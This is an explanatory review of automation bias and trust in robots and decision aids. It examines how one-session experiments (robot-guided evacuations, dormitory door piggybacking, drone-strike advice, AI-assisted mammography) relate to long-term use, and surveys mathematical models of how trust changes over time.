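# How trust in robots and automation changes with repeated use, and what one-session studies of automation bias can show

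## Automation bias, trust and habituation: the terms and the question

People show automation bias when they rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves, and so adopt its errors. This can happen wherever a machine advises, warns or acts while a person remains responsible for the result. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

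Much of the experimental evidence comes from participants who encountered the machine once, for an hour or less. Some of them followed a robot that was plainly faulty. The question is what the same people would do at their hundredth encounter. They may have learned by then to ignore the robot, or they may have stopped watching what it does. Anyone who uses a one-hour experiment to judge a machine that people will live or work with for years needs to know which. Researchers also use several of the terms needed to discuss this question loosely.

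### Errors, trust and reliance

The concept of automation bias grew out of studies in aviation and health care. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a writer might run a spelling checker and skip the proofreading.

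The shortcut can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a colleague's correctly spelled surname. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no signal, as when the writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports both kinds of error among people prescribing drugs with software that alerts them to dangerous orders. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than in a control condition without alerts. People also miss errors without alerts, so only the excess over the control rate counts as automation bias.

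Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, someone is complacent if their heating timer has failed twice this winter and they still never check the thermometer. Researchers have often inferred complacency from a missed failure. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, consider this somewhat circular and describe the alternative of comparing how often a person checks the system with how often they should. By that measure, a person can be complacent for years without making an error if the machine doesn't fail. Merritt and colleagues also cite studies that observed complacency in experts as well as novices, so practice does not necessarily prevent it.

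Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an ..." when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A driver who feels sure that the satellite navigation will find the hotel trusts it. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the turn that appears on the screen. Trust becomes overtrust when it exceeds what the system can do, as when the driver assumes that a year-old map includes this morning's road closure. Calibration is the match between trust and actual reliability. A driver has well-calibrated trust if they expect the device to get about one trip in fifty wrong and it does.

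Overtrust and complacency often occur together, but *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them. A person who overtrusts a system actively assumes it has a capability it lacks, while a complacent person has merely stopped watching it.

### Why a questionnaire and a record of behaviour disagree

Lee and See treat trust as one step in a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A driver who distrusts the satellite navigation but is lost, late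 and in heavy traffic will probably follow it anyway.

More than one experiment has found a gap between the trust people report and what they do. Aroyo and colleagues describe a study by Salem and colleagues in which a faulty robot made odd requests of its visitors. Its erratic behaviour lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect their willingness to comply, even when a request meant damaging property or leaking information. In the evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, participants also followed a robot that had already malfunctioned. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire meant to identify those prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers caught 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what the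 questionnaire would suggest.

The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites Yu and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between them. It also cites Schmitt and colleagues, who had people answer comprehension questions with a chatbot's help and found differences between the measures large enough that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

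Rating scales and behaviour are both imperfect measures of trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that an occasional rating reduces a changing attitude to one number. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that two people can make the same yes-or-no decision to rely on an aid while one thinks highly of it and the other does not. Merritt and colleagues add that workload can draw attention away from a machine even when trust in it is low. In their survey of 475 people, attitudes to monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check an automated system, even after accounting for their general propensity to trust machines. However, respondents were answering about imagined situations, and nobody observed them at work.

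To find out whether people follow fewer wrong instructions, researchers need to count what people do when the output is wrong. Falling trust scores over ten weeks of use do not establish this.

### Four processes behind "getting used to it"

People who use a machine repeatedly get used to it, and researchers often call this habituation. *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) uses the word for three different changes: one participant understood the exercises better as the sessions went on, another felt better prepared but reflected less because the interactions had become predictable, and surprise generally faded. These changes may not all affect automation bias in the same way.

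In psychology, habituation means something narrower, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. For example, the owner of a new clock soon stops noticing its tick. The definition that Rankin and colleagues updated in 2009, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, the response partly recovers after a break, and weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to one setting, so a nurse who ignores a beep on her own ward might react to the same beep on another.

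Habituation's effect on reliance depends on which response fades. If people habituate to an alarm, they act on fewer false alarms, so commission errors fall. They also act on fewer true alarms, which is dangerous but isn't an omission error as defined here, because the automation did give its signal. If people instead lose the brief alertness that a moving robot provokes, they have one less prompt to check its output, and their reliance on wrong output should rise. The alarm case fits the strict definition of habituation better, so lower reliance is the firmer prediction.

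A novelty effect is behaviour or an attitude that arises because a system is new and fades with exposure. For example, a family may ask a new smart speaker for the weather ten times on its first day but only twice a week a few months later. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) calls an interaction long-term once it outlasts the novelty effect, so the definition sets no fixed number of days. The effect can also return when a system changes. Research on large displays and virtual-reality classrooms, summarised in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), found that the effect was strongest just after a system was introduced or modified.

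As a robot's novelty fades, people should rely less on its wrong output if they had gone along with it out of curiosity or goodwill, and more if its strangeness had made them watchful. The usual expectation is that reliance falls, but the evidence for this mostly concerns engagement, meaning how much people use a robot. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024), for instance, describes children's engagement declining almost to nothing as novelty wears off, but a child who plays with a robot only once a month may still believe everything it gets wrong.

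*On the Novelty Effect in Human-Robot Interaction with Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard* (Nash, 2019) presents a philosopher's dissenting view of novelty as projecting the unknown onto what one already knows. On this view, a newcomer who obeys a guide robot might be treating it like a uniformed attendant. A bad analogy would then fade rather than excitement, which would bring novelty close to learning.

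People learn how reliable a system is by revising their expectations as it succeeds or fails. Lee and See describe trust as dependent on history, with a person's general disposition to trust mattering most in ambiguous situations and less as the relationship continues. Kohn and colleagues also say that this disposition has less influence as people gain experience. A first session therefore measures, to a fair degree, the disposition to trust that participants already had.

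Someone who expects a near-perfect machine and watches it fail should come to rely on it less. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a related case. Existing methods for robots to influence people assume that a person reacts to a given robot behaviour the same way every time. In online and in-person studies, these methods worked for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. Those people had learned the robot's habits, which is not quite the same as learning its error rate.

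Someone who starts out sceptical but sees the system succeed repeatedly will probably come to rely on it more, including when it is wrong. The risk is greater when errors are rare, because many people use the system for a long time without meeting one. If an aid errs at random once in 100 uses on average, about 82 per cent of people will have met no errors after 20 uses, and about 37 per cent will have met none after 100. Their confidence is reasonable given what they have seen, but it leaves them vulnerable when an error does occur. Merritt and colleagues likewise read the laboratory work as showing that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Overtrust can also go uncorrected when people do not notice errors, as Aroyo and colleagues point out.

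Even good calibration protects the user only partly. A driver may know that the satellite navigation gets 2 per cent of trips wrong but not know which ones. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that follows the system's strengths and weaknesses by function and by moment. A driver who has learned to doubt the device on new housing estates has some specificity, and can catch an error that they would miss if they knew only the overall error rate.

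Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people do a task after a safety or assistance system is introduced. For example, a driver whose car keeps its own lane may start answering messages on the motorway. Aroyo and colleagues cite a close description of the mechanism from Borenstein and colleagues, in which a person behaves riskily because they believe a robot will reduce the risk. This should increase reliance on wrong output, because people spend less time checking it, and even those with doubts are badly placed to act on them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs under the same conditions, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Merritt and colleagues remark that this shift in attention may be rational when the aid is highly reliable.

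Adaptation requires time and the freedom to rearrange the work. A participant with one prescribed task and an experimenter in the room has little of either, so a single-session study will tend to miss adaptation.

All four processes can occur in the same person at once. A flat error rate over three months could therefore mean that nothing changed, or that learning removed some errors while adaptation added as many.

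### First contact and the long run

Robotics researchers have worried about single-session studies since at least 2007. In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) looked back on studies of how robots should approach and pass people and wrote, as a caution rather than a finding, that such short-term results were likely to apply "only in 'first contact' scenarios". Those studies concerned distance and direction of approach, and nobody in them had to decide whether to obey a faulty machine, but the caution applies at least as well to trust. In *The dynamic nature of trust*, Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) complain that most empirical studies of trust in robots still use one-shot designs, which cannot show whether trust grows or declines. Most evaluations of navigation assistance, the field of *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, still last only a few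 hours.

A first-contact study overstates automation bias if the excess error it measures is larger than the excess the same people would show after long use, given an equally wrong output in the same task, and understates it if the later excess is larger. Suppose that 60 of 100 newcomers follow a wrong instruction, and 10 would have made the same mistake with no machine present, so the excess is 50 percentage points. If 20 of them follow such an instruction after months of use, and the unaided rate is still 10, the excess is 10 points and the first session overstated the long-run bias. If 80 follow it, the excess is 70 points and the first session understated the bias.

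The unaided rate needs measuring again at the later date, because people who have relied on an aid for months may have become worse at the task without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) raises this concern about surgeons. Studies also need to count commission and omission errors separately, because the same workers might learn to reject bad advice but stop looking for problems that the system does not flag. One short experiment would then overstate their later commission errors and understate their later omission errors.

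## One-session experiments with robots and decision aids

The best-known evidence that people follow a faulty robot comes from a mock fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, for a main experiment and some small follow-ups, and did not tell them what the research was about.

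Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot guided some volunteers competently, but led others into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before reaching the right one. In the conference room, with the door shut, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

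*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it guide badly minutes before. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette says he had expected some people to trust it, but not everyone. The share who followed it may have been slightly lower than the paper reports. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, gives 30 participants, of whom two were excluded by the researchers for unrelated reasons and two stayed in the room. On those figures, 26 of 28 usable participants, or 93 per cent, followed the robot.

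Everybody in the analysis followed the robot, so the experiment could not detect a modest loss of trust after bad guidance. It showed only that bad guidance stopped none of these people from following. This is only weak evidence about people in general, because that half of the experiment had 13 people. If a fifth of all people would refuse to follow such a robot, a sample of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

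The robot probably changed where people went. Georgia Tech mentions research in which people ignored nearby emergency exits and headed for the entrance they knew, so few of the volunteers would have chosen the back exit unprompted. However, the robot was pointing to an exit. Following it meant a detour through an unfamiliar part of a smoky building, a milder mistake than walking into a dead end.

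The follow-ups tested worse failures. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another variant, the robot directed people during the emergency towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette gave R&D World (2016) the totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the 26 from the main experiment leaves 16 people in the follow-ups, of whom 11 followed the robot, two waited and three took the marked exit. Most of the people directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but they were only a handful, since the 16 were spread over all the follow-ups. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

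Most participants said afterwards that the robot had seemed to know more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) recounts that several mentioned the sign on the robot's side, which lit up during the evacuation and made it look more legitimate. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure.

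Someone who believes that nobody would program a robot to mislead people is partly trusting the people behind the robot. That trust is reasonable in a university experiment, because researchers do not send volunteers into real fires. An office worker has less reason to place the same trust in a guide robot that the landlord bought.

In contrast, Georgia Tech reports that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes earlier. Urgency may explain the difference, but the way the choice arose may matter too. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot for guidance. The volunteers in the smoke encountered a robot that was already pointing, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to use it.

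The researchers imagined robots stationed in high-rise buildings to direct people out in an emergency. Occupants might pass such a robot every day for years and need it only once, so the experiment resembles this use more closely than it resembles daily use of a decision aid. Unlike the volunteers, who had seen the robot make one trip, occupants would know their building and might know whether the robot usually finds its way.

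### Whether the danger seemed real

A volunteer who has just filled in a questionnaire may well suspect that the fire is fake, and following a robot carries little risk if it is. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that participants know they are in an experiment, and that the validity of the data is uncertain if the emergency does not convince them. Wagner had worked on the 2016 experiment, and the paper describes the smoke used there as an attempt to make the emergency convincing.

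A later experiment with more people got much the same result. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers triggered a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The study included 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and tested two approaches to designing the robots. Overall, 95.28 per cent of participants followed the robot. This makes it unlikely that the 2016 result was a fluke of one small sample. It is weaker evidence of what people believed, because participants were unsuspecting before the alarm but had time to become suspicious once a robot offered to help.

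*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered virtual-reality repeat of a physical evacuation study, with matched surroundings and the same procedure. Participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearer ones they knew. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched between the two settings. The paper presents this as evidence that virtual reality is a valid way to study evacuation with robots.

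The match can also be read another way. People in a headset know that the fire cannot burn them. If they behave like people in a physical building, the headset may have caused something like real alarm, or the people in the building may not have been alarmed either. Exit choices and timings cannot separate these possibilities, but some measure of fear would help. Wagner and colleagues list grip strength and pupil size among the things a virtual-reality system could record. Neither setting contained a real fire, so the match cannot show how people would behave in one.

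Participants might also follow the robot because they think the experiment requires it. Wagner and colleagues designed their virtual procedure partly around this problem. Before any emergency, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit, then has them lead the way out of a building by whichever exit they like. During a later tour, it makes two obvious navigation errors. A fire or a gunman then appears, and the robot guides the participant away from clearly marked exits. Someone who still follows it has little reason to think the rules forbid leaving alone. In their 2022 paper, Wagner and colleagues predict that people will tend to follow, but they have no results yet. They also mention plans to measure trust in the robot over a series of sessions, which none of these evacuation experiments had done.

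If more participants followed the robot because they doubted the danger was real, the published rates overstate how many people would follow a robot that leads them the wrong way in a real fire. But people outside the laboratory can also doubt an alarm, since someone who has worked in the same building for ten years will have been through many drills.

### Curiosity at the dormitory door

On several evenings in March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the secure doors of two Harvard dormitories. The robot asked passers-by, who had no alarm to hurry them, to let it in or, in some trials, out. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others in behind them, and less than a week before the experiment all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and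 said it was making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies, to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but people could let the robot in without trusting it. One participant admitted that she did so solely to share the video on Snapchat, and many others asked the robot to repeat itself so that they could film it. The experiment measured compliance with a request rather than automation bias, because the robot gave no advice.

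The experiment also had no human visitor for comparison. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and dormitories differ, but by that standard the plain robot's 3 successes with 16 lone students look modest. People often hold doors for each other, and that habit may explain the 71 per cent success rate with groups as much as anything about robots does. *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016) reports that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

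In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it. Participants helped it in about half of the other trials. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and some participants raised the possibility only in the interview afterwards, so it is unclear how many were thinking of a bomb when they held the door. Booth and colleagues say that participants did not seem to be joking. They suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the threat, especially in a building with its own security staff.

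Booth and colleagues accept that a novelty effect may have played a part, but reply that meeting robots will become mundane and that people will then often judge unsupervised robots. If students find it rude to shut a door on a robot, they may plausibly keep helping after the novelty fades, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers excluded about ten people who had already heard of the study, and did not count participants who came back with friends to see the robot again. This kept prior knowledge of the study from affecting the results, but it also removed the people who were starting to get used to the robot. The researchers think that the overtrust may be fragile, and that news of a real security breach involving a robot would probably reduce it.

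Curiosity did not always lead students to let the robot in. One student froze when it spoke, then ran to fetch the security guard. Another backed away and used a different door about 20 metres off. Students who met the plain robot often called the situation "weird" or said they could not tell what it wanted, whereas almost everyone who met the version with cookies thought it was delivering them. An obvious purpose raised the share of lone students who let the robot in from 19 to 76 per cent. A delivery robot that had come every evening for a term would have an obvious purpose without any disguise. The first meeting could therefore understate how readily individuals would let a familiar robot in, even if it overstates how readily groups would do so for fun.

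### Advice that nobody could check

In the evacuations, participants could compare the robot's directions with the exit signs. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had only their own memory to compare with the robot's advice. They played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

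The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It did not actually process the pictures, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. The researchers showed participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, the rates were 67.3 and 66.7 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. A physically present humanoid had no more influence than its projection on a screen, and online the rates of reversed identifications ranged only from 65.1 per cent, for the least human-like machine, to 68.9 per cent.

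A reversal could correct a mistake, because the undergraduates' first answers were wrong in about 28 per cent of trials and a robot that disagreed with a wrong answer was right by luck. Accuracy is therefore a better measure of harm than the number of reversals. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Unlike the evacuation and dormitory studies, these experiments also recorded what the same people thought just before the machine gave its opinion.

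Many participants in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues probably had little basis for suspecting that the robot was faulty. The paper remarks that they might have been expected to notice, given that the robot disagreed with them half the time. But a participant who thinks they are right 55 per cent of the time should expect even a perfect robot to disagree in 45 per cent of trials, which is five or six times in 12, and this robot disagreed six times. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, although this is not quite an estimate of accuracy. They also received no feedback on whether they or the robot had been correct.

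A longer experiment of the same kind might produce similar results, because people cannot learn a robot's error rate if they never find out when it was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left out feedback to model decisions whose outcomes are unknown at the time. Some real operators may also go years without learning whether the robot was right. Others will eventually find out what was in the building, and 12 trials without feedback are a poor guide to how they would treat the robot after that.

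Participants may also have been deferring to the experimenters, since introducing a robot as a helpful partner implies that its opinion is worth considering. Holbrook and colleagues respond that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers, which suggests that belief in its competence played a part alongside any wish to conform. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). But they gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had deferred to the robot several times had a motive to rate it highly.

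Holbrook and colleagues write that their results have "disquieting implications" for military and police use of AI. Their participants were students and online volunteers. The researchers say the task was not particularly stressful, did not resemble real military procedures and needs to be repeated with trained personnel.

### Skilled readers and an unfamiliar aid

Radiologists have the training that Holbrook's participants lacked. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether this training protects them from wrong suggestions. According to HealthDay (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each case. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

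| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* quotes the study authors' conclusion that all radiologists can be subject to automation bias, whatever their expertise. The table supports this conclusion for this kind of reading session, because even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

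The differences in the last column compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they presumably include the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. If very experienced radiologists would get 70 per cent of such cases correct with no suggestion (an invented figure), wrong advice lowered their score by about 25 points and right advice raised it by 12. Choosing a wrong category also does not necessarily mean missing a cancer.

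The aid's first 10 suggestions were correct, so participants had a very short history of use that gave them a reason to trust it before it failed. This may have made the first error harder to catch. Afterwards the aid was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, which could have led participants to rely on it more or less if they noticed. An experimental reading also puts no patient at risk, so some participants may have checked less carefully than they would in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment among other studies of AI and diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

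The three rows of the table compare radiologists by their experience reading mammograms, and all of them were new to this aid. Skill at the task reduced the damage from wrong suggestions. Long use of the aid might reduce it further as radiologists learned which cases the aid handles badly, or might undo some of the benefit if they came to read fewer images closely themselves. A study of their first session with the aid cannot show which would happen.

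Dratsch's team planned to use eye-tracking next and to look for ways to present AI output that encourage critical engagement, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society that publishes the journal. Eye-tracking could show whether radiologists spend less time on an image when it comes with an AI suggestion. To find out whether that time shrinks over months, researchers would have to test the same radiologists again.

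## Models of how trust and reliance change with use

A radiologist who has read 50 mammograms with an unfamiliar aid has barely started to learn what it gets wrong. Psychologists and engineers have written equations for how trust in a machine changes from one use to the next, and for when a person leaves a task to it. They fitted these equations to experiments that lasted between an hour and three days, so applying them to months of use is extrapolation. Researchers can still use the models to work out when a first session should overstate or understate later errors.

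### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, using automatic controllers, manual control or both. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Trust depended on whether a fault had occurred and on how efficiently the plant had run, measured as total output divided by total input.

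Lee and Moray's first statistical model used only the current trial's fault and efficiency. That left out memory, and Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials. They therefore added terms for the previous trial:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance on that trial, and F(t) is the fault, if there was one. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. The constant φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ do the same for the previous trial's performance and fault. The last term, a(t), is random noise.

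Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, say that a value of 0.5 for φ₁ described the inertia of trust well in an earlier study with a similar task. At that value, ignoring the other carry-over terms, a fault that lowers someone's trust by two points leaves it one point lower after the next trial and half a point lower after the following one. The trust people start with fades at the same rate. Only about a thousandth of it remains after ten trials, so in this model first impressions are almost gone within an hour or so of steady use.

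Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model includes no explanation of why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and faults that may not be available for other tasks. The model also gives a fault the same effect on the sixtieth trial as on the second, which seems unlikely if the person has been learning in between.

### Trust against self-confidence

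In 1994, Lee and Moray reported that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on how their trust in the automation compared with their confidence in running the plant by hand. In Lee's doctoral experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave the same result, and the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

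Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, call this the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis". They apply it to operators who rely too little on alarm systems, and point out that these operators may be overconfident in their own abilities, whether or not they also distrust the alarm.

The comparison between trust in an aid and confidence in one's own skills can shift over long use, because either can change. Workers whose manual skills have faded may lose confidence in them and rely more on an aid, even though they trust it as much as they did on the first day. Monthly trust questionnaires would not reveal this increase in reliance.

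In Gao and Lee's simulation, an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, and the operator switches between automatic and manual control only when this difference crosses a threshold. The researchers compared 100 simulated operators with 24 real ones, who had run the juice plant in four-minute trials. The real operators usually spent either all of a trial under automatic control or none of it, and the threshold reproduces this pattern. The simulation accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in the four conditions of the experiment, although the researchers chose some of its settings to fit the same data.

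If the threshold is real, trust can decline for some time without affecting behaviour, and then behaviour can change abruptly. A study that ended before the change would show no drop in reliance on the machine.

The simulation also accounts for whether operators can see how well the automation works when they aren't using it. An air traffic controller can monitor the radar's performance without relying on it, but the only way to judge a photocopier's sorting function is to use it. Someone who gives up on a faulty sorter therefore can't discover that a technician has repaired it. In the model, when people can't observe how capable the automation is, their belief about its capability drifts back towards what they first assumed. People who leave everything to the machine, in turn, get no new evidence of how well they would manage alone.

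Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues never learned whether the robot had been right, so under this model they would stay near their starting belief however many trials they completed.

### What people bring and what they learn

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's paper and separated three sources of trust. Dispositional trust is the trust a person brings to any machine because of their personality, beliefs and background. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the person's mood and workload. Learned trust comes from experience of the particular system. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that situational trust can change in seconds or minutes and learned trust over hours or days, while dispositional trust takes years or decades to form.

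Long use builds learned trust, but it does not necessarily remove situational trust, since a fire would be just as urgent for an office worker who had passed the guide robot every day for a year. A staged emergency is therefore a better guide to later behaviour if people followed the robot because the situation was urgent than if they followed it because they assumed that robots generally work.

Learning also depends on which errors people see. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and colleagues in which people lost more trust in automation when it failed on easy tasks than when it failed on difficult ones. People could therefore trust two systems differently even if both have the same error rate.

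Rhim and colleagues suggest that the basis of trust changes too. They borrow a sequence from research on trust between people, in which trust rests first on whether the other party can be expected to perform, then on accumulated knowledge of them, and finally on a sense of shared values. If the sequence applies to automation, one-session studies would mostly capture the first stage. Their position paper presents no data, and it is an open question whether anyone reaches the third stage with a software tool. Anyone who does may become slower to suspect the tool's errors than its record alone would justify.

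### Trust as a running count

A Bayesian model treats trust as an estimate that a person revises after each success or failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like counts of successes and failures. Each success adds a fixed amount, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds another, wᶠ, to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

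Suppose both amounts are 1 and someone starts at Beta(4, 2), as if they had already seen four successes and two failures. Their trust is 4/6, or 0.67. After 20 successes it is 24/26, or 0.92. After 19 successes and one failure, it would be 23/26, or 0.88.

Trust changes more slowly when the starting numbers are larger, even if their ratio is the same. Someone who starts at Beta(40, 20) also has a trust of 0.67, but 20 successes raise it only to 0.75. A failure lowers trust less the later it comes. If the first output is wrong, trust falls from 0.67 to 0.57 for the person who started at Beta(4, 2). If the failure comes after 200 successes, that person's trust falls only from 0.990 to 0.986.

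With many observations the starting numbers cease to matter. If the system succeeds in a proportion r of cases, trust settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

When the two weights are equal, this is simply r, and the person ends up perfectly calibrated. But Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most of their participants. They illustrate the model with weights of 50 for a failure and 20 for a success. With those weights, trust in a system that is right 95 per cent of the time settles at 0.88, and it stays there however long the person uses it. (A rating of 0.88 on a sliding scale is not necessarily a belief that the system is right 88 per cent of the time, so this does not prove that such people are undertrusting it.)

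The data came from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector helped them and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's ratings, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for Lee and Moray's older model, which Guo and Yang had modified to use only the detector's record of successes and failures. The comparison therefore does not show how well the original model would have done.

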